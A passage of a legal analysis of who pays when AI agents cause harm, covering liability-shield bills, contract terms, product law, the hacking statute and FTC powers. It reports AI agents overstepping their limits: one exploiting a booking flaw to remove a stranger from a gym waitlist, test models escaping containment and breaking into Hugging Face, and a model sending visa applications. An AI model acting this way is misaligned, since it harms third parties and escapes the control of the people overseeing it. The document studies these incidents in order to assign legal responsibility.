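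The bill's definitions make the protection broader than it first appears. An "error" includes a false output that a reasonable developer could have foreseen would cause harm, which negligence law would usually cover. A "developer" includes any company that sells an AI product under its own name, even if another company trained the model. If a software firm builds a prescribing assistant on another company's model and the assistant recommends a dangerous dose, both companies could be immune. The patient could sue the doctor, but would recover nothing if the doctor had reasonably trusted the assistant. The bill therefore places responsibility on the professional, not on deployers in general. The immunity probably wouldn't cover an agent that breaks into another company's computers, since a break-in is hard to describe as a false or incomplete output.

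The RISE Act had no cosponsors in April 2026, according to the American Institute of Physics tracking page *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025*. In June it was still in the Senate Commerce Committee, where it had started (PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025*). Like the other bills in this Congress, it will lapse in January.

The Illinois bill, SB 3444, concerns much larger accidents. State Senator Bill Cunningham filed it in February as the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026). It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations or over $100 million in computing. Their developers would not be liable for "critical harms", meaning the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from something the model does with "no meaningful human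 intervention" that would be a crime if a person did it.

To get this protection, a developer must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. It must also have published a safety protocol, followed it before releasing the model, and published a report on its test results at release. A developer with a similar protocol could qualify instead by agreeing to follow the European Union's requirements, or by giving a federal agency access to its models for testing.

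Under SB 3444, a careless developer whose agent did $50 million in damage to a port would get no protection, because the loss is too small. If the same carelessness led to $1.2 billion in damage, the developer could owe nothing. Weil wants developers to owe more as the risk grows toward catastrophe, and the bill would do the opposite. He called it "pretty indefensible" in an interview for Munis (2026), *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*. Anat Lior, a Drexel University law professor who specializes in AI liability, told Munis that companies engaged in highly dangerous activities are not usually protected by a test based on intent or recklessness. Anthropic opposed the bill as a "get-out-of-jail-free card".

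OpenAI testified in favor of SB 3444, an Illinois bill that its sponsor had described as "an initiative of OpenAI". In April a company spokesperson said the bill's approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while still getting the technology to people and businesses. In May OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer wrote to the Illinois Senate that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444". She said that OpenAI had backed the bill as a step toward consistent national standards and that it had not taken a position on the liability provision, according to Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*.

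That explanation is hard to accept given the bill's text. SB 3444 makes publishing the protocol and the report a condition of the exemption, not a requirement, so a developer that published neither would break no rule and would remain liable. Without the exemption, very little of the bill is left to support. Still, OpenAI had disowned the exemption four months before Bessent told Congress that the labs were asking for one.

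On May 22, the Illinois Senate sent SB 3444 back to its Assignments Committee, the last action the General Assembly has recorded on the bill. In July, Illinois enacted a different law, which OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed (Zimmermann, 2026, *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*). It requires the largest developers to have annual outside audits from 2028, and state officials will enforce it. The law gives victims no new right to sue, as the law firm McDermott notes in *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*.

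### How the law divides a loss

Even without an exemption, a developer may owe only part of a loss or none of it. Under American product law, a company that supplies a part is liable if the part itself was defective, or if the company played a substantial role in fitting it into the finished product and the combination was defective. A company that sells a sound valve to a boiler maker is therefore not usually liable when the boiler maker puts it in the wrong place.

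A developer could argue that its model, like the valve, worked properly and that the deployer connected it to something unsuitable. The argument is weaker if the developer helped make the connection. In 2026 OpenAI launched a subsidiary that places engineers inside businesses to set up AI tools, as Transformer reported. If those engineers had connected the freight company's agent to its email, OpenAI would have trouble arguing that it only supplied a part. The argument fails if a court finds the model itself defective.

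When a jury divides fault among several companies and one cannot pay, states differ on who covers its share. Under several liability, each company pays only its own percentage, so the victim does not recover a bankrupt deployer's share. Under joint and several liability, which Arnold recommended, the developer would have to pay that share.

The best argument for limiting developers' liability for misuse is that a user who has a model commit a crime does so deliberately. That user may bear the whole loss if the court decides that the developer did not have to guard against the crime, just as a kitchen knife maker does not pay for stabbings. But courts do hold companies responsible for failing to prevent crimes they should have expected, and developers now publish long reports on the crimes their models could assist, which could be used to show that they expected them.

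### What the contracts say

Developers and their customers can also agree in advance how to divide losses. OpenAI's *Business Terms*, in wording from about November 2023, limit what either side can owe the other under the agreement to the amount the customer paid in the previous 12 months. With some exceptions, neither side owes the other for lost profits. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such contracts, gives the same 12-month limit in a machine-written summary of the terms as of May 2026 on its page *OpenAI Business Terms*. According to competitors' terms quoted on the site, Cohere, a Canadian developer that sells mainly to businesses, also limits liability to 12 months of fees, and Anthropic excludes lost profits and other indirect losses, subject to an exception.

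These limits bind only the developer and its customer. The port didn't sign the contract, so it can sue the developer for the full $50 million. The developer would then turn to the contract's indemnities, which are promises to cover the other side's losses when an outsider sues.

Under the 2023 wording, the two sides indemnify each other against very different claims. OpenAI promises to cover customers against claims that its services infringe intellectual property, such as a copyright. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on November 13, extend this promise to the models' output for customers who build on them. The customer promises to cover OpenAI against claims related to any application it builds on OpenAI's models or to use that breaks the agreement. The 12-month limit doesn't apply to either promise.

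If the freight company had built its agent under those terms and paid OpenAI $200,000 in the past year, OpenAI would owe it at most that amount under the contract, unless OpenAI had been grossly negligent. The freight company could owe OpenAI the entire $50 million that the port won.

The indemnity might not work well in practice. Many states will not make one company pay for another's negligence unless the contract clearly provides for it, and the 2023 wording does not mention OpenAI's own negligence. An indemnity is also worth only as much as the customer can pay. A large bank could negotiate different terms, but a small deployer probably couldn't.

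### The fitness class

In August 2026, Australia's ABC reported a case that shows how hard it can be to divide fault, and The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* describes it in detail. A man named Andrew asked an agent to get him a place in a popular gym class. The agent used Anthropic's Claude and ran on OpenClaw, a free open-source program that lets a model operate other software. It found that it could book classes months further ahead than the gym allowed. It also found that the booking system did not check who was canceling a reservation, and it removed a stranger from first place on a waitlist, which moved Andrew from fourth to third.

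Andrew told the agent to undo this, but it couldn't because the system did check who was joining a waitlist. He then had the agent report the flaw to the gym's software provider. The stranger lost a place on the waitlist, not in the class, and apparently never heard why.

Accounts differ on what Andrew had asked for. According to the ABC's reporting, as The Next Web relates it, the agent removed the stranger before Andrew asked about the waitlist. Schneier's *AI Genie in the Wild* (2026) quotes an account in which Andrew first asked whether the agent could move him to the top, and Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) gives the same order. If Andrew asked first, the security researcher Florian Roth has a point when he says that Andrew requested something no legitimate feature could provide. Otherwise, the agent clearly removed the stranger without being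 instructed to.

Andrew set up the agent himself, so he was in effect both deployer and user. To separate the roles, suppose instead that he subscribed to a booking assistant that a small company had built on Claude. The agent removed 40 people from a course they had paid for, and each lost $250, for a total of $10,000. A jury assigns 20% of the fault to the developer for releasing a model that would interfere with strangers' bookings, 50% to the small company for letting the agent send any request to the gym's system, and 30% to Andrew for asking to jump the queue. These percentages are invented, and another jury might choose quite different ones.

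| Rule | Developer | Deployer | User | Deployer's total if it must indemnify the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence, divided by fault | $2,000 | $5,000 | $3,000 | $7,000 |
| Strict liability for the developer alone | $10,000 | $0 | $0 | $10,000 |
| Developer exempt, others divide the loss by fault | $0 | $6,250 | $3,750 | $6,250 |

The last column shows that strict liability falls hardest on the small company if the indemnity is valid, even though the rule looks hardest on the developer. This is why Arnold wanted Congress to restrict such contracts as well. Exempting the developer could also leave the gym's customers $2,000 short. The table's figures are based on the deployer and user taking over the developer's 20%, but the law might make them pay only their own percentages.

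The first row would change if the agent acted before Andrew asked. The jury might then reduce his share to 10% and increase the developer's to 40%, so the developer would owe $4,000 and Andrew $1,000. A fair division therefore depends on having a record of the session. The jury could also assign a share to the gym's software provider for leaving out a basic check. Hayden Delaney, an Australian technology lawyer, listed the operator of the vulnerable system among those who might be liable, along with the user, the designer of the agent software and the model's developer. He told the ABC it was unknown who would pay under Australian law.

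### The same assistant on an open-weight model

Suppose the small company uses an open-weight model instead of Claude. The developer published the weights for free, and a cloud company runs the model on its computers for a fee. The developer can't see what the agent is doing or cut off its access, so the jury might reduce the developer's share to 10% and give the cloud company the other 10%.

| Rule | Developer | Host | Deployer | User |
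|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence, divided by fault | $1,000 | $1,000 | $5,000 | $3,000 |
| Strict liability for the developer alone | $10,000 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Developer exempt, others divide the loss by fault | $0 | $1,111 | $5,556 | $3,333 |

Strict liability works badly here. The developer earned nothing from the assistant and has no business contract with the company that built it, so it could not charge for the risk and, in most cases, could not shift the loss to anyone else. A legislature could instead make the host strictly liable, since the host has paying customers and can shut an agent down. But a host that runs thousands of models knows little about most of them, and a deployer could avoid the rule by running the model on its own machines.

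The case for protecting developers is therefore stronger for open-weight models than for models like Claude, at least for accidents of this size. It is weaker for catastrophes, because a developer can't take back published weights. SB 3444 would require a developer's protocol to describe how it monitors for critical harm only to the extent that the developer deploys the model itself. A company that published its weights and let others run the model could qualify for the exemption without any monitoring.

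### Who can prevent an uninstructed act

Lior told Axios that the companies building the most advanced models are often best placed to bear the main responsibility, but that hosts and deployers may deserve a share when their choices contribute to harm.

Deployers and users can take some useful precautions. After the gym case, the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles cybersecurity for the government, advised people to give agents only low-risk tasks and to have a person review and approve what they do (ASD 2026). The journalist Graham Barlow now tells his agents to use only the options an ordinary user has and to take no irreversible step without asking. This is easy to do, and a jury might reasonably expect it of a business. But a customer cannot know whether the model will obey. OpenAI's 2023 terms make customers "solely responsible" for evaluating the model's output and forbid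 them to try to discover the service's underlying components.

Lummis's bill acknowledges this problem, finding that limited transparency makes it difficult for professionals to judge when to use an AI system. Disclosure would help a doctor who wants to know how often a model misreads an X-ray. It would help less with an agent that looks for a flaw in someone else's website, because the developer may not know in advance that it will. The developer can at least find out by running the agent many times. Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorized actions in 122 test runs, according to The Next Web. A small business might not see its first one until after the damage is done.

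The developer's advantage also grows as agents become more common. In the earlier example, only 10 of 1,000 customers let the model act on live systems, so it was cheapest for those 10 to supervise it. If all 1,000 did, supervision would cost $20 million a year. If the developer could spend $5 million to train the model to leave other people's bookings alone, it could prevent the harm more cheaply than its customers could. No developer can yet do this reliably, but a deployer would need access to the model's weights even to attempt it.

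A legislature that accepts the case for limits could protect developers from liability for what users tell a model to do, but keep them liable for what it does without instructions. SB 3444 would instead have protected developers when a model acted with "no meaningful human intervention", which is when deployers and users have the least control.

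## Whether existing federal law reaches acts no human ordered

Trump's claim that the government already has "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies is about half right. If a company's AI agent breaks into a computer that nobody told it to enter, federal prosecutors have no good charge against the company, because the hacking law punishes people who mean to break in. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act more easily because it does not have to prove intent, but it can seldom fine a company for a first violation.

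On June 2, about five weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that made AI-assisted hacking a priority for prosecutors. It names three statutes, which cover identity documents, computer intrusion and wire fraud. A president can tell prosecutors which laws to enforce first, but only Congress can create a federal crime, so the order can help them prosecute an act no human instructed only if that act already breaks one of those laws. Wire fraud requires an intent to defraud and the identity-document offenses require knowing conduct, which leaves the intrusion statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, as the remaining candidate.

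### The hacking law, element by element

*AI Gone Rogue*, a legal alert from the law firm Ballard Spahr (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), describes the July break-in. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills with some safeguards turned down. The test environment's only link to the outside was through third-party software that relayed traffic. On July 9 the models found a flaw in that software and reached the open internet. Two days later they broke into Hugging Face's live systems, where they took about 17,000 actions. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16, and OpenAI identified its own models as the cause some days later.

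The offense closest to these facts is intentionally accessing a computer without authorization and obtaining information from it. Two of its elements are easy to establish. Hugging Face had plainly not authorized the agents, which used stolen credentials and software flaws to get in, and the agents took information. In *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face*, the London law firm Mishcon de Reya concludes from OpenAI's account that the same conduct by a human would probably fall under the act.

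It is less obvious who "accessed" Hugging Face. On August 4 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, ruled in *Amazon v. Perplexity*, a case about a shopping agent that worked through its users' own computers. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the court took the statute's word "whoever" to mean a person, not a software tool. The court held that the user had accessed Amazon's computers, and that Perplexity, which made the agent, probably had not, because its servers never contacted Amazon's directly. The court left open whether the result would change if an agent were more autonomous or contacted a website from the company's own servers. OpenAI had no outside user and ran the agents itself, so if anyone accessed Hugging Face, OpenAI did. But WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA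 and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) reports that the court also urged caution about expanding an anti-hacking statute to new technologies, and OpenAI's lawyers would surely cite this in its defense.

The charge fails on intent. In 1986 Congress changed "knowingly" to "intentionally" in this offense, and the Senate report explained that the act had to be the person's "conscious objective". OpenAI told its agents to attack practice systems, which it was entitled to do. Similarly, a man at a shooting range whose bullet clears the wall and hits a neighbor may have been criminally careless, but he did not intend to shoot the neighbor.

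The statute contains other offenses for damage, and some of them tolerate carelessness:

| Offense | Unauthorized access | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| Taking information | Must be intentional | Not required |
| Sending harmful code | Not required | Must be intentional |
| Reckless damage | Must be intentional | Reckless is enough |
| Damage with financial loss | Must be intentional | Accidental is enough |

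"Damage" means impairing data or a system, or making either unavailable, so agents that only read and copied files may not have caused any. Hugging Face's cleanup costs would count as loss.

Cohen and colleagues think that the reckless damage offense gives prosecutors a plausible theory. OpenAI ran models that were good at exploiting software flaws, gave them a task that called for it, reduced their safeguards and left a link to the outside, which a prosecutor could call reckless. But recklessness about damage is not enough. The essay *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* notes that "there's no such thing as negligently hacking someone," and the second column of the table shows that the offense also requires intentional access.

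Under the two precedents in the Ballard Spahr alert, a prosecutor need not prove that the defendant intended the damage, but they do not remove this difficulty because in both the defendant intended the entry. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that copied itself across university, government and military computers and crashed many of them. An appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991 because he had meant the program to get into computers he had no right to enter, although he had not meant to crash any. In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), a court let a claim proceed over a remote software update that Porsche had chosen to send and that had caused unintended damage to a car.

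### How prosecutors prove what a company intended

A company has no mind, so prosecutors rely on an employee's intent. In *New York Central Railroad v. United States* (1909), the Supreme Court upheld a railroad's conviction for illegal rebates that its manager had paid to sugar shippers. Under the rule that federal courts built on that case, a company is guilty if an employee commits the crime with the required intent, in the course of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit.

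Paul Ohm, the Georgetown law professor who testified to the Senate in September, said that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on the break-in would make them read like an indictment with a confession in it, according to *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026). But that replacement also adds the missing element of intent. An employee's intent counts as the company's, while an AI agent is not an agent in the legal sense. The Restatement (Third) of Agency states that a computer program cannot be one.

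According to *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*, the legal news site Above the Law assessed intent by looking at what the models were trying to do. The essay objects that this practically makes the model a legal person. In *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026), Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, made the narrower point that an agent's intention would be hard to attribute to its developer. He said it would be "a pretty big stretch" to say the companies meant this to happen.

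None of this protects a user who tells an agent to break in. Federal law treats a person who willfully causes a criminal act as if he had done it himself. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) contrasts that case with two harder ones. In one, the user gives a vague instruction to an agent with known hacking skills, and the question is how foreseeable the intrusion was. In the other, the agent does something that neither its developer nor its operator anticipated, and intent is very difficult to prove. The July break-in lies between these two. OpenAI knew its models could hack, since it was measuring how well they did it, but that does not show it expected them to leave the test.

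### Whether earlier incidents could fill the gap

Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, argues that only the first company this happened to could plead ignorance. After a second, third or fourth incident, he told Johnson, a company that runs similar tests must at least know what its agents can do. California alleges in its suit against OpenAI that the company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing and missed warnings before the July attack, as YAC News' *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (2026) reports.

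If California can prove this, it would be good evidence that OpenAI was reckless. It might even show a kind of knowledge. Suppose that one test in 1,000 ends with an agent inside a stranger's computer, and a developer runs 5,000 tests. The chance of at least one break-in is then

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%.

Criminal lawyers usually say that a person knows a result will follow if he is practically certain of it, and this developer would be practically certain of a break-in. But courts do not normally apply that rule to statistical certainty. A company that builds enough skyscrapers can be nearly sure that a worker will die, yet nobody charges it with knowingly killing him. Knowledge would not be enough anyway, because of the change Congress made in 1986. Under Justice Department guidance, prosecutors must also be ready to prove the defendant was aware, at the time, of the facts that made the access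 unauthorized. A developer that expects a break-in somewhere this year does not have that awareness about Hugging Face on July 11.

Two other doctrines help prosecutors a little. Some courts let a jury add together what different employees knew, as an appeals court did in *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). If one researcher knew that the agents tended to escape and another knew that the relay software was exposed, the company might be treated as knowing both. Later courts have been reluctant to combine employees' states of mind in the same way to establish intent. The other doctrine is willful blindness. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the Supreme Court held that it requires a defendant to believe a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it, and that recklessness is not enough. A developer that turned off its logs to avoid seeing where its agents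 went could meet that test, but one that only monitored them badly would not.

If an employee saw an agent inside another company's computer and let it continue, the access would arguably be intentional from that moment, and the company would be liable along with the employee. According to *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*, nobody at OpenAI knew that Hugging Face was involved until the attack was over. Prosecutors could check that claim by having a grand jury subpoena logs and messages.

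Some former prosecutors think existing law is enough to bring a case. Michael Zweiback, who led the cyber section of the US attorney's office in Los Angeles, told Tucker that the Justice Department has statutes it can use against a company that tests its agents recklessly. If an escaped agent does serious damage, he said, the department will have to decide whether to make an example of its developer. Leonard Bailey, who headed the department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not consider a charge under the act as it stands. Bailey's position is more convincing, because Zweiback does not explain how reckless testing becomes intentional access.

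Jack Nelson, a security executive and lawyer at the software company Ivanti, compared a developer to someone who owns a tiger and leaves the cage unlocked. The comparison fairly describes carelessness, which Congress can make a federal crime. The Clean Water Act, for example, punishes negligent discharges, and BP pleaded guilty to negligently polluting the Gulf of Mexico after the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010. The hacking law has no equivalent provision for negligence, but the Hawley-Murphy bill would add one for AI agents.

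### The visa applications

The Super Intelligence Force described the actions of Anthropic's model as "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems". Neither adjective fits the visa applications well. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that, according to a State Department official, the model used the publicly available form on the department's website. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer who searched a license plate database in return for money had not broken the federal hacking law, because he was allowed to use the database. Sending useless applications through a public form is likewise a misuse of access that the government gives to everyone.

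The word "fraudulent" suggests the federal law on false statements, which makes it a crime to knowingly and willfully make a materially false statement to a federal agency. A separate statute covers false statements in visa applications. A statement is material if it could influence the agency's decision, so the 20 forms could qualify even though the State Department processed none of them. But a prosecutor would have to show that a person knew false information was going to the government. The staff who set the task had given the model a practice copy to fill out, and making up an applicant for an exercise is not lying to anyone. The false-statements law does not cover the false homicide tip, because the Philadelphia police are not a federal agency.

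Anthropic found the incidents in late September and contacted the State Department on October 8. Its silence in the meantime could be criminal only if some other law had required it to speak. A more realistic danger is that a company makes a false statement when it does report. An employee who knowingly told the State Department that there had been five applications, when there had been 20, would commit the offense regardless of what the model intended. BP's guilty plea included a count of obstructing Congress, for misleading it about how fast the oil was leaking.

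### What the Federal Trade Commission could do

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair or deceptive practices in commerce, and neither ban depends on intent. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid, and its benefits do not outweigh that injury. It is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them.

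The FTC has applied the first test to computer security. Hackers broke into the hotel chain Wyndham's systems three times in 2008 and 2009 and stole guests' card details, and in 2015 an appeals court agreed that the company's weak security could be an unfair practice. Wyndham had not intended the thefts either. In a case against OpenAI, the FTC would argue that the company tested dangerous agents behind a weak barrier, and that the people who kept data and models on Hugging Face could do nothing about it. The FTC would have to show that those users suffered, or were likely to suffer, a substantial injury. If the agents were mostly trying to learn how OpenAI scored the test, as METR found, OpenAI would reply that they had little reason to take anyone's personal data. The FTC would have an even weaker case over the visa applications, since no consumer seems to have lost anything.

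A deception case would depend on what the company had said. In an interview with MLex (2026) about similar state laws, Vivian Dong of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology said a state might build a false-advertising case after the Hugging Face break-in. The FTC has more practice with this kind of claim. According to Forkast, the agency polices differences between what AI vendors promise and what their software does, but largely leaves the behavior of agents alone. The September 29 accord may give the FTC more grounds for deception cases, since a company that publicly promised outside audits and then dropped them could face one.

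The FTC's remedies are limited. For a first violation of Section 5, it can generally order a company to change its conduct but cannot fine it, and in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) the Supreme Court took away the agency's usual, faster way of getting consumers their money back. The company can be fined if it then breaks the order. Such orders typically last 20 years and often require regular outside assessments, so a successful case against OpenAI would impose something much like the advance rules that the administration declined to back, but only on that company. The order would also have to be specific. In 2018 an appeals court threw out an order requiring the medical laboratory LabMD to keep its data reasonably secure, because the order was too vague to enforce. Writing a precise order about containing AI agents would be difficult while developers are still working out how to contain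 them.

| Incident | Action | Against | What the government would have to prove | Prospects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Hacking charge | OpenAI or an employee | Someone meant the agents to get in, or saw them inside and let them continue | Poor on the public facts |
| Hugging Face | FTC unfairness case | OpenAI | Weak containment was likely to injure consumers substantially | Plausible |
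| Hugging Face | FTC deception case | OpenAI | It misled customers about the safety of its tests or models | Depends on its statements |
| Visa applications | False statement charge | Anthropic or an employee | Someone knowingly and willfully sent false information | Very poor |
| Visa applications | FTC unfairness case | Anthropic | Consumers suffered or risked a substantial injury | Poor |

### The federal record so far

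By early December 2026, no federal agency had announced a charge, penalty or settlement against an AI developer over an uninstructed act. Hugging Face had contacted law enforcement in July, but the FBI had not announced an investigation by September 24, when Tucker reported on the question. FBI Director Kash Patel had told Congress the week before that the bureau needed to pursue people who create models "with the intention to commit a criminal act", a description that would exclude OpenAI and Anthropic. Attorney General Todd Blanche said only that the Justice Department would investigate anyone associated with AI who breaks criminal law.

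On September 30, the day after the accord, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over risks to consumers. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026) reports that the inquiry opened in the summer. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026) relays an ABC News report that the agency is looking at unfair or deceptive acts and could issue formal demands for information. The FTC also plans to ask METR for information. It has not said which conduct it is examining, so the inquiry may have little to do with acts no human ordered.

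### What stood behind "must"

In its October 9 statement, which Curi and colleagues published in full, the Super Intelligence Force said companies "must" disclose incidents but cited no statute. It called the process "not optional" and "a critical national security obligation", and referred to a memorandum of understanding that Trump had secured with the leading labs, presumably the accord. But the accord is voluntary, and none of its four layers requires companies to report incidents to the government.

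Other laws offer limited help. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 provides for mandatory reports by companies that suffer an incident, due within 72 hours, so if it applied to the July break-in at all, the duty to report would fall on Hugging Face. In 2023 President Joe Biden issued an order under the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, that made developers of the largest models report their safety test results. Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office, and his task force did not invoke the act.

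The administration has influence over these companies without any such law, because it buys their products and they want its goodwill before a release. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that Trump has already turned a "voluntary" framework for new models into something like a licensing system without explicit authority from Congress. A company may well decide that reporting is wiser, but if it refused, federal lawyers could not ask a judge to penalize it on the basis of the October 9 statement.

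Ferguson, one of the task force's leaders, chairs the FTC, which can order companies to file special reports under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act. Companies that fail to file face daily penalties. In September 2025 the commission used that section to question OpenAI, Meta and five other companies about companion chatbots. A similar order could require every leading developer to list, by a fixed date, each time one of its agents got into an outside system.

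## What civil courts can do about harm from AI agents

Civil courts are more promising than criminal courts for cases like the Hugging Face break-in, because the plaintiff does not have to prove intent. The main difficulty is that an agent is more likely to cost people money than to injure them, and negligence law often does not compensate purely financial losses.

### Negligence

A plaintiff in a negligence case has to prove that the developer owed her a duty of care, and that it breached that duty and so caused her harm. She also has to show that the harm is of a kind that courts compensate.

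Duty is usually easy to establish when someone is physically hurt. A company that creates a risk of injury generally has to take reasonable care toward anyone it could foreseeably injure, including strangers. If an agent shut down a hospital's ventilators, its developer would owe the patients that duty even if none of them had ever used an AI model.

Breach is harder to prove because AI development has few settled norms. A patient suing a surgeon can call another surgeon to testify about normal practice. But only a few companies train the most advanced AI models, many of the experts work for them, and their methods change every few months.

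A developer may also reply that its competitors do no better. OpenAI has complained that California's lawsuit singles it out over a challenge that every major lab has identified. This argument would help in a negligence case but would not be a complete defense. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to pick up the weather forecast. Few tugboat owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held the owner responsible anyway, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

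The plaintiff must then show that the missing precaution would probably have prevented the harm. In the Hugging Face case this looks simple, since the agents could not have reached the internet if OpenAI had cut the test environment's one link to it. It is harder to show when the alleged mistake was in how the developer trained the model, because a model can behave differently each time it runs, so nobody can replay the accident exactly.

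Experts could run the same task many times instead. Suppose the agent breaks out in 30 of 1,000 runs with ordinary training and in 6 of 1,000 with extra safety training. The extra training prevents about 80% of break-outs, so it probably would have prevented this one. If the developer has the only copy of that version of the model, the plaintiff would need a court order to test it.

### Inferring fault from the accident

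A plaintiff can sometimes prove carelessness without identifying the specific mistake. Anat Lior told Axios that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may reasonably infer fault from that alone, without detailed access to the car's data.

Lawyers call this kind of inference *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". In the English case that made it famous, *Byrne v. Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window onto a man in the street. He couldn't say what the warehouse staff had done wrong, but barrels don't usually fall out of windows if people handle them carefully. American courts generally allow the inference if that kind of accident seldom happens without negligence and the defendant controlled whatever caused it.

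OpenAI controlled the agents and the test environment, so the second condition would not be difficult. Whether careful developers' agents also escape is much less clear, and the inference depends on the answer. Suppose half of all tests are careless, and agents escape from 20 in every 10,000 careless tests. If they escape from only 1 in every 10,000 careful tests, the chance that a given escape came from a careless test is

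20 ÷ (20 + 1) ≈ 95%.

If agents escape from 15 in every 10,000 careful tests, the figure falls to 20 ÷ (20 + 15), or about 57%, and few judges would say that such an accident seldom happens without negligence. Lior's example works well because everyone knows that a competent driver stops at a red light. A plaintiff suing over an agent that breaks into another company's computers would be wise to have evidence of specific failures too.

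### Calo's view

Ryan Calo predicts that courts are unlikely to hold AI developers strictly liable if the courts see AI as socially useful. His prediction has a basis in older doctrine. Many courts still decide whether an activity is abnormally dangerous using six factors from the Restatement (Second) of Torts, including whether the activity's value to the community outweighs its dangers. Judges who use AI themselves may well decide that its value does.

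Gabriel Weil wants judges to add advanced AI to this category, but judges have rarely extended it, so Calo's prediction seems more likely to be right. That prediction is less certain for tests of hacking agents with their safeguards removed, because such tests are far from common and obviously dangerous.

Calo also told Axios that the threat of negligence suits can get developers to test and control their models better, and compared this to the effect of such suits on computer security. This can happen without many verdicts. Once one developer adopts a precaution after an accident, a lawyer suing another developer can ask why it did not do the same. In August, OpenAI said it was building more isolated test environments, tightening restrictions on internet access and adding monitoring. Courts generally don't let a plaintiff use improvements made after an accident as proof of earlier negligence,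 because that would discourage companies from making them. But someone harmed in a later accident can cite OpenAI's measures as evidence of what was feasible, whether the suit is against OpenAI or a competitor.

The standard would therefore rise mostly after accidents, and only as fast as developers learn about one another's precautions.

### Losses that are only financial

A plaintiff who proves carelessness may still lose because of the kind of harm she suffered. Under the economic loss rule, a company that carelessly injures someone or damages their property generally has to pay for that person's resulting financial losses, but not for the losses of others who merely depended on the person or property.

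California's Supreme Court applied the rule in *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019). A gas well near Los Angeles leaked for almost four months, and thousands of residents temporarily moved out. Local businesses that lost their customers sued the gas company for negligence. The court held that they could not recover because the leak had not injured them or damaged their property. The judges worried that there would be no sensible limit on claims, since if a shop could recover, its suppliers could claim for lost orders and their employees for lost wages.

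The port case shows how much this matters for AI agents. Suppose the developer had been careless after all, and the $50 million loss consisted of the amounts below.

| Loss | Amount | Could the victims recover it in negligence? |
|---|---|---|
| Families' crushed belongings | $1 million | Yes |
| Businesses' crushed goods | $4 million | Yes |
| The port's repair costs and lost fees | $15 million | Perhaps, if corrupting its data counts as damaging its property |
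| Costs to businesses whose undamaged goods arrived late | $30 million | Probably not |

The developer would owe between $5 million and $20 million for an accident that cost $50 million, depending on whether the court counts altered or deleted data as damaged property. Courts disagree on this. The 40 customers in the hypothetical fitness-class case, who lost $250 each, might also have trouble suing the developer for negligence, though they could ask the gym for a refund.

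Hugging Face would face the same problem. If the agents only read and copied files, its losses were mainly the cost of investigating the intrusion and securing its systems. California's computer crime law lets an owner sue for such expenses, but only if someone gained access knowingly, so the company would meet the same difficulty that stops federal prosecutors.

One exception is *J'Aire v. Gregory* (1979), in which the same court let a restaurant sue a building contractor whose delays lost it business, because the contractor knew that its work directly affected that restaurant. A developer that sets up an agent for a particular port might have a similar relationship with the port, but it has none with a company it has never dealt with, even if its agent visits that company's website.

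### Defective products

In a product liability case, the plaintiff may not have to show what a careful developer would have done, but she has to show that the AI system is a product and that it was defective. American courts have traditionally applied product liability to tangible objects. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became critically ill after relying on a guide to wild mushrooms. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in the book were not a product, although it suggested that software might be one.

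Even if software counts as a product, its opacity makes a defect harder to prove. An article in the National Law Review suggests developers may argue that no specific piece of programming produced a given output, so a plaintiff cannot point to a safer alternative. This argument seems stronger for a chatbot's choice of words than for an agent's access to other people's computers. For an agent, the safer alternative can be a restriction around the model, such as a list of approved websites, which a plaintiff can describe without knowing how the model works.

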